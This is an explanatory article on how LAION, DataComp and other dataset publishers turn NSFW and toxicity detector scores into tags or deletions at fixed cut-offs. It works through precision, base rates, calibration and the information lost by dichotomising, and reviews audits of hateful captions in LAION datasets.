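# Safety tags in released training datasets: how fixed NSFW and toxicity cut-offs shape what models are trained on

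## How a safety score becomes a tag, and why some researchers object

Safety tags are labels, such as "NSFW" or "toxic", that publishers of large training datasets attach to images and text that may be unsafe. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work" and in most of these datasets means sexual or pornographic content. "Toxic" roughly means rude, hateful or threatening. People who train models use the tags to decide what to leave out, so a publisher's tagging method shapes the models that others train.

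The datasets come from the open web. A typical image dataset starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pairs each picture's address with its alt-text, the caption provided for readers who cannot see the picture. The largest datasets hold billions of pairs, too many to check by hand, so publishers rely on a detector, a program that estimates how likely an image or text is to be unsafe under a given definition.

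A detector gives each item a raw score, usually between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). To act on these scores, somebody has to pick a cut-off, the score at which an item starts to count as unsafe. Suppose a detector gives a photograph from a swimwear catalogue a score of 0.35. The photograph counts as safe if the cut-off is 0.5, but unsafe if it is 0.3. The lower cut-off is stricter, because it removes more items, and the higher one is looser. The tag records only whether the photograph counted as safe or unsafe, not its score.

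Text is tagged the same way. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran captions from web datasets through pysentimiento, an open-source toolkit. Its hate-speech detector returns three scores: one for hateful language, one for whether the text targets a specific group, and one for aggression. One caption, worded like a political headline, said that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs. It scored 0.902 for hateful, 0.024 for targeted and 0.449 for aggressive. With a cut-off of 0.5 on each score, the caption would be tagged only as hateful. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would add the aggressive tag. Some readers will doubt that the caption is hate speech at all, and they could not tell from a "hateful" tag alone whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99.

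A detector can flag a harmless item (a false positive) or miss an unsafe one (a false negative). A stricter cut-off generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A detector could avoid this trade-off only if it scored every unsafe item higher than every safe one.

### What a publisher can release

A publisher who has run a detector can delete every item that scores past the cut-off. DataComp, a large image-text dataset built for comparing filtering methods, takes this approach. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), its curators use several toxicity detectors to discard images or text flagged as NSFW before the main filtering step, so the flagged items are missing even from what the study calls the "raw dataset". A downstream user (anyone who trains a model or builds another dataset from a released one) can filter such a release more strictly but cannot recover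 the deleted items from it.

Tagging leaves the items in the dataset. If the publisher releases only the tag, users can only keep or drop everything marked "NSFW". Releasing the raw score lets users choose any cut-off, though they then have to work out what kind of content scores 0.3 or 0.7. Some publishers also recommend a cut-off, which users may override but many will presumably adopt. The fullest release would add a threshold-sensitivity evaluation, which tests what is kept, what is removed and what models learn at several cut-offs.

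Actual datasets mix these forms, and LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) has used most of them. LAION is a non-profit whose image-text datasets have been used to train well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion. It published a tag in 2021, a score in 2022, and in 2024 a dataset from which it had deleted items using fixed score cut-offs.

### LAION-400M: a tag with no score behind it

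The 2021 dataset, LAION-400M, contains about 413 million English image-text pairs. Its tags depend on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, arranged so that an image and a text that fit each other get similar embeddings. The usual measure of fit is cosine similarity. For an image with embedding $v$ and a word $w$ with embedding $t_w$, it is

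$$s(w) = \frac{v \cdot t_w}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t_w \rVert},$$

which rises towards 1 as the two embeddings come to point in the same direction.

Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, describes the tagging rule. Put as a procedure, it runs:

1. Compute the CLIP embedding of the image.
2. Compute the embeddings of a fixed list of category words. Most are ordinary, such as "selfie", "illustration" or "landscape". Some are NSFW words, such as "porn" and "sex".
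3. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and every word on the list, and find the two words with the highest values.
4. If both are NSFW words, tag the image "NSFW". If exactly one is, tag it "UNSURE". If neither is, tag it "UNLIKELY".

This rule ranks words by their similarity to the image and looks only at the top two, with no cut-off on the scores themselves, which can give odd results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one image has similarities of 0.21 to "porn", 0.20 to "sex" and 0.19 to "selfie". It gets the tag "NSFW". Another image, with 0.24 to "selfie", 0.23 to "illustration" and 0.22 to "porn", gets "UNLIKELY", although by CLIP's measure it is closer to "porn" than the first image is. The tag also depends on which other words are on the list. Adding more ordinary words will change some "UNSURE" images to "UNLIKELY", while adding synonyms for "porn" will shift some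 tags towards "NSFW".

The NSFW column in LAION-400M held a word instead of a score, so users could not apply a different cut-off. They could do so for how well captions fitted their images. LAION also used CLIP to measure that similarity, dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, and published the scores of the rest, so a user who wanted better-fitting captions could raise the cut-off to 0.32 or 0.35. The documentation for TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library that people used to load the data, lists the similarity field as a decimal number and the NSFW field as a class label with four possible values.

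*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the release included the CLIP embeddings of all the images, so a user with the skill and computing power could still have built a new detector on top of them. That would have been a research project, whereas filtering on a column takes one line of code. LAION suggested filtering. Schuhmann told users that they could extract a "safe" subset by removing the samples tagged NSFW, or by filtering more strictly on caption fit.

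LAION also used the tags to delete images. The pipeline dropped any image tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" if its caption contained words related to children or teenagers. It then compared embeddings again, this time with category texts suggesting minors, and dropped images for which such a text was the closest or second-closest match. A last pass did the same with animal words. LAION took these steps to keep out potentially illegal material. They also removed many harmless images, which Schuhmann accepted because the supply of further images was vast.

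Schuhmann describes the NSFW tagging as strict too, accepting more false positives to get fewer false negatives. After a hand check of 3,456 samples, Schuhmann said the tagging could improve but thought this was not an issue because NSFW images made up less than 1% of the total.

### LAION-5B: a score, a cut-off and some leftover tags

LAION-5B followed in March 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, about 2.3 billion of them in English. The announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), lists a column called punsafe, which gives the probability that an image is unsafe according to LAION's own detector. The dataset paper, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), lists an NSFW score between 0 and 1 for each pair and reports that the detector classified 3% of images as NSFW.

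A percentage like that requires a cut-off. For the announcement's statistics, Beaumont counts an image as unsafe if its score exceeds 0.5. This yields 2.9% of the English part, 3.3% of the multilingual part and 3% of the part with no identifiable language. Beaumont seems to have regarded 0.5 as strict, since he warns that these proportions may exceed the true ones. He adds that users may choose other cut-offs for a different balance of precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that are flagged). He reports no experiment comparing cut-offs, and as far as the announcement shows, 0.5 is simply the midpoint of the scale.

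Birhane and colleagues say that LAION recommends 0.5 as the cut-off for filtering. Beaumont's wording is weaker. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a number in the publisher's own statistics is likely to become the default even if no one recommends it.

How did LAION build the detector? In an appendix to the paper, Schuhmann and colleagues explain that they first trained an image classifier of a standard type, EfficientNetV2, and then switched to a simple neural network that takes CLIP embeddings as its input. For training data they searched LAION-400M for images whose embeddings lay close to keywords for five categories, and added pictures from two art collections. This gave them 682,550 images:

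| Category | Training images |
|---|---|
| neutral | 369,507 |
| porn | 207,969 |
| drawing | 39,026 |
| sexy | 37,914 |
| hentai (pornographic drawings in the Japanese style) | 28,134 |

The team counted "neutral" and "drawing" as safe and the other three categories as unsafe. The appendix describes this split for the EfficientNet model, whereas the final detector outputs a single number. Under this split, 40% of the training images were unsafe, compared with the 3% of the dataset that the detector later flagged. Most of the category labels also came from CLIP, because the team gathered the images by searching for keywords in CLIP's embedding space. A detector trained on these labels therefore learns CLIP's associations between images and words such as "sexy".

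The EfficientNet model caught 96.45% of NSFW test images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. The detector behind punsafe is a different model. Beaumont gives its accuracy as 0.961 on 3,000 hand-labelled images, without separate rates for missed NSFW images and wrongly flagged safe ones. That test set was balanced between safe and unsafe images, unlike LAION-5B. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation still offers the detector, which was made for LAION-5B, as a tool for flagging or filtering images in other people's collections.

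The evidence suggests that LAION-5B did not completely replace tags with scores. In the paper's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's contents and uses, Schuhmann and colleagues tell users to check each sample's "boolean flags", which are yes-or-no values. The same paper describes LAIONIDE-v2, an image generator trained on roughly 25 million pairs from the English part of LAION-5B. Its developer removed pairs whose "nsfw" field read "NSFW" or "LIKELY". In *Report*, a complaint about illegal content on LAION's page at the hosting site Hugging Face, a user asks how an item removed from the multilingual part came to be flagged "UNLIKELY", one of the three values from 2021.

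Most likely, some files carried the old style of tag while the scores were distributed separately. Beaumont notes that punsafe was available either as a separate collection, which users had to match to the main files, or in files with the columns already joined. Someone who downloaded a main file and skipped the matching may well have had only the tags. The LAIONIDE filter refers to "LIKELY", which is not a value in the 2021 scheme. If the field held the old three values, the filter removed the images tagged "NSFW" but kept every image tagged "UNSURE".

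### Who should choose the cut-off?

LAION says users should decide which tagged samples to include, according to their task. In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues write that, apart from illegal content, they tagged potentially offensive samples rather than removing them, partly to encourage research on dataset curation. They ask developers to state which subsets and tagged images they used, for example in a model card, a short document that describes a model's training and intended uses. They warn against relying on the tags to produce a truly safe, "production-ready" subset, and they recommend the dataset for academic research only.

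An appendix to the same paper repeats a more reassuring claim from the announcement. According to this claim, anyone can see on LAION's search page that the tags filter out almost all unsafe results, which should give confidence that a generator trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. This is hard to reconcile with the warning in the main text, and a hurried reader could come away with either message.

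LAION later made more of the filtering decisions itself. It withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION's release note (2024) describes two versions of the replacement, Re-LAION-5B. Besides removing links that child-protection organisations had identified, LAION deleted items from one version if their punsafe score exceeded 0.95 and their text also triggered a keyword filter. For the other version, called "research-safe", it set the threshold at 0.45, aiming to remove most NSFW images. It chose that value by visually inspecting earlier snapshots, and the filter removed 176 million pairs, about 3% of the original. LAION applies the 0.45 threshold to all further datasets it derives from this one.

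Birhane and colleagues had made their case against fixed cut-offs the year before, in a passage headed "The dangers of thresholding". The passage is a single paragraph, and the argument is clearer with its steps set apart:

1. Downstream users may filter on the tags they are given, so the publisher's cut-off affects the quality of the data they train on.
2. Any cut-off leaves errors behind.
3. How much unsafe content is acceptable depends on what the data is for, so a cut-off fixed in advance cannot be right for every use.
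4. Therefore users should set the cut-off, and publishers should give them the information to do it well.

The first step is a modest claim about behaviour, since the paper says only that users "may" do this. Birhane and colleagues also write that some LAION releases had tags based on predefined thresholds like 0.5, but this needs correcting for LAION-400M, whose tags came from the ranking of words. The argument still holds, because users cannot choose a different cut-off when the publisher has reduced either a ranking or a score to one word. Birhane and colleagues had this problem themselves when they wanted to test whether images with high NSFW scores also had hateful captions. They could not do this with LAION-400M's tags, so they ran the analysis only on the English part of LAION-5B.

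The second step covers more than the detector's mistakes about images, because the detector behind punsafe does not process captions. The authors' audit found hateful captions beside images that fell on the safe side of 0.5, and even a perfect image detector would pass those pairs. The authors also caution that filtering without attention to context can erase marginalised languages, identities and experiences.

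The third step in the argument concerns who should set the cut-off. Birhane and colleagues argue that a predefined cut-off assumes everybody accepts the same amount of NSFW content regardless of use, and they think the data's users should decide how much is acceptable. They give the example of two image generators, one that illustrates children's stories and one that produces stock photos. The developer of the first may want to filter out more. That developer might set the cut-off at 0.2 and lose the swimwear photograph discussed earlier, which scored 0.35, while the stock-photo developer might set it at 0.6 and keep the photograph. If they have only a tag made at 0.5, the photograph gets the same tag as a landscape that scored 0.01, and the first developer cannot tell the two apart.

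A better detector would reduce errors in the second step, but it would not settle the third, because sexual content comes in degrees. Two developers who agree on what a picture shows can still disagree about whether they want it in their training data.

The authors ask publishers to provide the "raw values of *multiple types* of hateful content detection approaches", based on both text and images, along with "evaluations of what kind of content different thresholds filter out". Dataset users would then set the final cut-offs based on that information.

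LAION-5B already met part of this request by publishing a raw score for NSFW images. Schuhmann and colleagues also ran a second detector, Q16, to find other inappropriate content such as violence and degradation, but their list of metadata columns includes no Q16 score and no score for hateful captions. The release also does not compare cut-offs. Both sides agree that the user should decide, but they disagree about how much a publisher must provide for the user to make a meaningful decision. Birhane and colleagues argue that existing tests of content filters fall well short because they measure success only by accuracy, without any examination of what the filters removed.

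## What is lost when a score is cut to a tag: the arithmetic

Accuracy, the share of items a detector gets right, can look excellent when unsafe items are rare, even if the detector is of little use as a filter. The hand check of LAION-400M is a good example. Schuhmann gives four counts for the 3,456 samples:

| | Unsafe on inspection | Harmless on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as NSFW | 4 | 73 |
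| Not flagged | 8 | 3,371 |

The tags agreed with the annotators on 3,375 samples, an accuracy of 97.7%. A rule that never flagged anything would have scored 99.7%, because only 12 samples were unsafe.

The tagging looks worse when measured by precision and recall. Of the 77 flagged images, 4 were unsafe, so precision was 5%. Although the tagging was meant to be strict, it caught only those 4 of the 12 unsafe images, so recall was 33%. A user who dropped every flagged image would have lost 73 harmless ones and lowered the NSFW share from 0.35% to 0.24%.

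With only twelve unsafe images in the sample, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 14% to 61%, so the tags may have caught more than half of the unsafe images or only about one in seven. The interval for precision, about 2% to 13%, is low throughout. Schuhmann does not explain how the annotators counted images tagged "UNSURE". If they counted these as unflagged, some of the eight misses may have carried that tag, and a cautious user could have dropped them too. The sample also leaves out the harmless images that LAION had flagged and then deleted, so the tagging rule probably produced more false positives than the table shows.

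If the sample's rates hold across LAION-400M, about 9 million of its harmless images are flagged and about 1 million unsafe ones are not. The second estimate is based on only eight images.

### Why rare content makes for poor precision

Some of the blame for that 5% belongs to the base rate, the share of all items that are unsafe. Call the base rate $r$, the detector's recall $s$, and the share of harmless items it wrongly flags $f$. Then

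$$\text{precision} = \frac{r s}{r s + (1-r) f}.$$

Take a detector that is right 96% of the time on unsafe items and on harmless ones, so that $s = 0.96$ and $f = 0.04$. Here is what it does to 10,000 items:

| Base rate | Unsafe items | Unsafe items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,800 | 200 | 96% |
| 3% | 300 | 288 | 388 | 43% |
| 0.35% | 35 | 34 | 399 | 8% |

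Every row uses the same detector. As unsafe items become rarer, it catches fewer of them and flags more harmless items by mistake.

This matters because developers often test detectors on collections with a far higher share of unsafe items than the web has. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues tested their first NSFW classifier for LAION-5B on 1,000 images from each of five categories, three of which counted as unsafe, so the base rate was 60%. With the error rates they report, precision was about 95%. At a base rate of 3%, the same error rates would give a precision of 27%.

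The 96% that LAION's final punsafe detector scored on a balanced test does not imply a precision of 43% on LAION-5B. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flagged about 3% of the dataset. If it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless images, it would have flagged more than 3% even if the dataset contained nothing unsafe. It must therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary web images than the table assumes. We can't tell how much smaller without a hand-checked sample from LAION-5B.

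### What a cut-off assumes about costs

How bad a precision of 8% or 43% is depends on how much a user minds each kind of error. Every cut-off implies a relative weighting of those errors, even if nobody chose that weighting deliberately.

Suppose an image has a score $p$, and suppose the detector is calibrated, meaning that of the items it scores 0.3, about 30% are in fact unsafe. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of losing a harmless image and $C_{FN}$ the cost of keeping an unsafe one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the user removes the image, it turns out harmless with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. If the user keeps it, the expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Removing is cheaper when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

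$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions may also have costs. It can therefore be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan's example is a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The cut-off depends only on the ratio between the harm of a false positive and the harm of a missed case, so the rule is easier to use than it looks. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) consider a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. They put the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5 and the benefit of operating on a real cancer at 80, which gives a cut-off of 5/85, or about 6%. When such numbers aren't available, they suggest asking how many false positives a person would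 tolerate to find one true case. For a dataset, the question is how many harmless images a developer would give up to remove one unsafe image.

| Cut-off | What it assumes, if scores are calibrated |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | keeping an unsafe item is 9 times worse than losing a harmless one |
| 0.2 | keeping an unsafe item is 4 times worse |
| 0.5 | the two errors are equally bad |
| 0.6 | losing a harmless item is 1.5 times worse |
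| 0.98 | losing a harmless item is 49 times worse |

The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.6 are the earlier hypothetical choices of the children's-story developer and the stock-photo developer. Developers of Stable Diffusion have used both the lowest and highest cut-offs in the table, 0.1 and 0.98. A publisher who releases only a tag made at 0.5 chooses that row of the table for every developer.

Judging a detector by its accuracy also favors the middle row, because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove this and argue that the two errors are rarely equally serious in practice. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability), where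 more than half of the papers used it.

Dropping the flagged samples from LAION-400M removes 4 unsafe images and 73 harmless ones, or about 18 harmless images for each unsafe one. The filter is worth using only for someone who would accept that trade. The children's-story developer would give up only four harmless images per unsafe one, and so should ignore the tag, despite being the more cautious of the two. Because the tag's precision is uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 50 harmless images per unsafe one.

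The rule assumes that costs add up from item to item, but a handful of unsafe images among billions may do a model no harm while a few million do a lot. It also gives every harmless image the same value, although a photograph of a rarely pictured group may be much harder to replace than another product shot. Elkan allows costs to differ between examples, and a user who could estimate them would need different cut-offs for different images. The rule also doesn't suit some developers who work to a quota. Someone who needs exactly 100 million images will want to remove the highest-scoring ones first and stop on reaching the target, which requires ranking the images by score.

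### When a score is not a probability

LAION presents punsafe as a probability, and NVIDIA calls the detector's output a "probability score". Even a highly accurate detector can produce scores that aren't true probabilities, and there is reason to doubt these scores because 40% of the images in LAION's training set for the detector were unsafe.

Elkan proves how a probability should change when the base rate moves from $b$ to $b'$:

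$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

(This is the theorem rewritten in terms of odds.) It assumes that the unsafe images in the two collections are alike, that the harmless ones are too, and that only the proportions differ. Suppose punsafe were correct for a collection that is 40% unsafe, and a user applied it to one that is 3% unsafe. Then:

| Score | Actual probability of being unsafe |
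|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 29% |
| 0.98 | 69% |

Under these assumptions, a user who picks a cut-off of 0.5 because the two errors seem equally bad would remove some images that are 96% likely to be harmless. That would make sense only if keeping an unsafe image were about 22 times worse than removing a harmless one. To treat the two errors as equally bad, the user would need a cut-off of about 0.96.

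I would not use this table to correct punsafe, and the reason is that its assumptions are shaky.

LAION later added more examples to its training data, and images found by keyword search differ from ordinary web images in more than their proportions. The table does show how much a score could differ from a probability while the detector still ranked images well.

Good ranking is often enough to repair the problem. Elkan advises finding the cut-off by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple models whose scores are usually too close to 0 or 1 but tend to put examples in the right order. According to Flores and colleagues, earlier work showed that choosing the best cut-off this way amounts to recalibrating the model. For a dataset, a developer could look at 200 images scored near 0.3, count the unsafe ones by their own definition, and repeat this at 0.5 and 0.7. With only a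 tag, the developer cannot target the doubtful cases, and finding unsafe images without doing so is slow. LAION checked 3,456 images by hand and found 12 unsafe ones.

Some detectors produce scores that are hardly worth publishing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares models that screen chatbot conversations and images. One of them, ResponseGuard, has a calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 4.3%, which a one-parameter correction reduces to 1.5%. Another model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, puts 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so publishing them would give users almost nothing beyond a tag. When this model was limited to flagging only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

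Calibration also holds only for the kind of content tested. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, the general-purpose model Gemma-2-9B has a calibration error of about 17%. Models built for moderation are better calibrated and raise fewer false alarms, but they can miss more when content falls outside the categories they were designed for.

### Why a tag cannot be turned back into a score

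A user cannot recover an item's score from its tag. By checking a sample, the user can learn at most the average risk of the items that share a tag. In LAION-400M's sample, that average was 5% for flagged images and 0.24% for the rest.

Suppose a publisher flags 1,000 images at a cut-off of 0.5, of which 600 score 0.55 and 400 score 0.95, and the scores are calibrated. The stock-photo developer, whose cut-off is 0.6, would like to keep the 600 and remove the 400. With only the tag, the developer sees a group that is 71% unsafe on average and removes all of it. Of the 600 images it wanted, it loses 270 harmless ones, which it would have kept even though the other 330 were unsafe.

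Running the detector again would recover the scores, provided that the publisher has released the detector and the images are still online.

### Adding flags together

Publishers often run several detectors and remove an item if any one of them flags it. This "or" rule catches more unsafe items, but the false positives pile up. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, and detector $i$ wrongly flags a share $f_i$ of harmless items, the combined share is

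$$1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_k).$$

If three detectors each wrongly flag 4% of harmless items and their errors are independent, removing every item that at least one of them flags will remove 11.5% of the harmless items. Take the same 10,000 items, 3% of them unsafe, and suppose each detector catches 96% of the unsafe ones. One detector misses 12 unsafe items and removes 388 harmless ones. Three detectors miss almost none and remove 1,118 harmless ones. The two extra detectors therefore remove 730 more harmless items to catch 12 more unsafe ones, or about 61 harmless items for each extra unsafe one. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, so adding two more would usually catch fewer extra unsafe items and remove fewer extra harmless ones than in this example.

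When one flag is enough to remove an image, the strictest detector has the most influence. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large text-to-image dataset, reports filtering with three NSFW detectors. Two give scores, to which the team applies cut-offs, and the third gives only a yes or a no. Images just past the first detector's cut-off are only mildly unsafe, by the team's account, and many of those the second rejects are mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe. A user with the scores could loosen the second detector's cut-off and leave the first alone, but a user with only three tags can require two flags instead of one and cannot make any detector less strict.

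### What statisticians found about splitting a scale in two

Medical statisticians have complained for decades about "dichotomising", or replacing a measurement such as blood pressure with a label such as "high" or "normal". Altman and Royston (2006) explain in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that splitting a variable at its median reduces a study's power to detect a relationship as much as discarding a third of the data would. The split also treats people just above and just below the line as very different, and it hides any curve in the relationship. In one study of liver disease, a model that used the full measurement of bilirubin, a substance in the blood, explained 31% more of the variation than one that used a median split.

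NSFW tags do not split at the median. They mark a small group at one end of the scale, and this is worse. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* cites a result by Jacob Cohen that a correlation shrinks further as the cut moves away from the mean. For a normally distributed variable and a weak linear relationship, the share of information that survives is

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{q(1-q)},$$

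where $q$ is the share of items above the cut, $z$ is the position of the cut in standard deviations from the mean, and $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve there. A median split keeps 64%, which is Altman and Royston's loss of about a third. A cut that flags 3% keeps only 16%. Detector scores need not follow a normal curve, so the second figure is a rough guide at best.

The damage also shows up in clinical trials. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) describes a study of 21,435 trials, two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. The yes-or-no trials had more participants on average than the others, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Some outcomes are naturally yes-or-no, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reducing a continuous measurement to yes or no.

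This applies directly to researchers who study datasets, as Birhane and colleagues found with LAION-400M. It applies less directly to filtering, because a developer must eventually keep or drop each image. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* draws the same distinction in cancer research between decisions, which need categories, and analysis, which doesn't. Still, a decision with two outcomes does not require data with two values. One commenter on Erik's post gave the example of a track coach, who records each runner's time rather than just "fast" or "slow", even though each runner either makes the team or doesn't.

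*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* defends cut-offs fixed in advance for small medical datasets, where they can make results easier to reproduce. Altman and Royston warn against trying several cut-offs and reporting the most convincing one. A developer with raw scores could do this, whereas two teams that filter on the same published tag at least start from the same data. But a publisher can also give teams a common starting point by recommending a cut-off and releasing the scores with it.

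### When a tag is enough

If all users of a dataset agree on how to weigh the two errors, and the publisher has set the cut-off to match, having the score would not change what any of them keeps. This is most plausible for a dataset with one narrow purpose. A tag may also suit users who have no time to study scores. Wynants and colleagues make a similar point about emergency medicine, where risk groups tied to a recommended action help doctors act quickly.

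Users who weigh errors differently can also share a tag if hardly any items score between the cut-offs they would choose. LAION-5B is a partial example. A cut-off of 0.5 flagged about 3% of the original dataset, and when LAION later filtered at 0.45, it also removed about 3%. A user choosing between those two values could probably have worked from a tag. We can infer little from this about the much wider range between 0.1 and 0.98. The examples in *MONET* shade gradually from clearly safe to explicit, with no obvious gap in the middle.

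A publisher could also release a tag with more than two levels. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a moderation model that scores text from 0 to 100 and suggests cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose use. With tags for the four resulting bands, users could apply any of those cut-offs, but not one in between or outside them, such as 10. Altman and Royston note that using four or five groups can lose quite little information.

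Publishers can easily check most of this by counting the items in each score band before they discard the scores. They should look at the counts as well as the percentages, since 1% of LAION-5B is more than 58 million images.

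## Audits of image datasets: what lies on each side of the cut-off

Birhane and colleagues made a count of this kind for captions, which led them to object to fixed cut-offs. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They drew 100,000 captions from each of LAION-400M's 32 files and LAION-2B-en's 128 files, or 3.2 million and 12.8 million in total, and ran them all through the hate-speech detector pysentimiento.

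### Hateful captions at every cut-off

The audit's main measure is the Hate Content Rate, the percentage of captions that score above a cut-off $t$. For $N$ captions with scores $p_1, \dots, p_N$, it is

$$\psi(t) = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of captions with } p_i > t}{N}.$$

If 5 captions in 1,000 score above 0.5 and 2 of those score above 0.9, the rate is 0.5% at the 0.5 cut-off and 0.2% at the 0.9 cut-off. Birhane and colleagues calculate this rate separately for the hateful, targeted and aggressive scores, and again for captions that exceed the cut-off on any of the three.

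At a cut-off of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M (95% interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en (0.341% to 0.347%). The samples are so large that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Across the full datasets, these rates amount to about 1.2 million captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en.

Birhane and colleagues also plotted the rate as a curve over the range of cut-offs, because comparing datasets at a single cut-off could mislead. If one dataset held many mildly rude captions and another held fewer but vicious ones, the first would look worse at 0.3 and the second at 0.9, and either could look worse at 0.5. The curve for LAION-2B-en lay above the one for LAION-400M throughout, for all three scores, so their finding that the larger dataset was worse does not depend on the choice of 0.5. Developers who want a stricter cut-off can also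 use the curve to see how many captions it would remove.

The team suggests two possible reasons why the newer dataset was worse, but tested neither. LAION may have drawn on poorer parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. It had also lowered the required similarity between a caption and its image from 0.3 to 0.28.

The rates are less certain than the comparison, because nobody had validated pysentimiento on alt-text. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how its results vary across kinds of English or topics. If the detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless captions, those errors would make up more than a quarter of the 0.344%. But they would affect both datasets, so they are less likely to explain the difference between their rates.

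### Hateful captions beside images that pass

The audit also tested whether images with high NSFW scores tend to have hateful captions. This test used only LAION-2B-en, because LAION-400M has tags instead of scores.

In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched LAION-400M for words such as "Nun" and "Latina" and repeatedly found NSFW images. They also compared the dataset's NSFW tags with a crude check for words like "porn" in captions and web addresses, and concluded that the tags were unreliable for filtering.

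In LAION-2B-en, an image's NSFW score had a correlation of 0.227 with its caption's hateful score, 0.215 with its targeted score and 0.076 with its aggressive score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the highest correlation shows that image scores account for only about 5% of the variation in hateful scores.

Birhane and colleagues then split the sample at a punsafe score of 0.5. Above the split, 6.25% of captions had a hateful score over 0.5. Below it, 0.24% did. To see where most of the hateful captions are, one also needs the size of each group. Beaumont reports that 2.9% of LAION-2B-en scores above 0.5, which gives the following for every million pairs:

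| | Image flagged | Image not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 29,000 | 971,000 |
| Share with a likely hateful caption | 6.25% | 0.24% |
| Likely hateful captions | 1,810 | 2,330 |
| Share of all likely hateful captions | 44% | 56% |

A flagged image is 26 times as likely as an unflagged one to have a hateful caption. But unflagged images outnumber flagged ones 33 to 1, so more than half of the hateful captions belong to images that pass the filter.

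The split is approximate, because these figures imply an overall rate of 0.41% and the audit measured 0.344%. The two rates would agree if only 1.7% of the sampled images were flagged, in which case 69% of the hateful captions would belong to unflagged images. Filtering at 0.5 therefore leaves between 56% and 69% of the hateful captions in the dataset.

The cut-off only partly explains this, since punsafe does not account for captions. The audit found some captions about sexual violence against women paired with inoffensive images. A stricter image cut-off would remove such pairs only by chance, and it would also remove many harmless ones. Adding a filter on a text score would target these captions more directly. Among the unflagged images, about as many captions had a hateful score between 0.25 and 0.5 as had one above 0.5, so lowering the text cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25 would remove roughly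 twice as many captions.

Pysentimiento's training may also have distorted the comparison. Its developers trained it to detect misogyny and racism, and it gave a caption describing a dominatrix scene a hatefulness score of 0.967. If it often mistakes pornographic language for hate, the 6.25% is too high, and an even larger share of the truly hateful captions is on the safe side of the cut-off. Mistaking ordinary captions for hate would have the opposite effect, because it would make the 0.24% too high.

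### DataComp's cut-off of 0.1

DataComp's curators filtered both captions and images, and much more strictly. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023, *DATACOMP*) started with about 16.8 billion image-caption pairs and scored the captions with Detoxify, an open-source detector for toxic comments. They discarded a pair if any of Detoxify's seven scores, which include toxicity, insult and sexually explicit language, exceeded 0.1.

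The team had no labelled captions to test this on. It took a random million and spot-checked captions at different cut-offs, settling on 0.1 because that seemed to catch NSFW text well. Some NSFW captions still got through, and the detector struggled with innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English. Going lower produced far too many false positives, as the share of captions flagged on four of the seven scores suggests:

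| Detoxify score | Flagged at 0.1 | Flagged at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Toxicity | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| Obscene | 0.8% | 33.4% |
| Insult | 1.4% | 35.0% |

The same change in cut-off doubles the number of captions flagged as sexually explicit and multiplies the number flagged as insults by 25. A developer worried only about sexual language could tighten the cut-off for that score with only a modest loss of captions, but not if a single cut-off applies to all seven scores.

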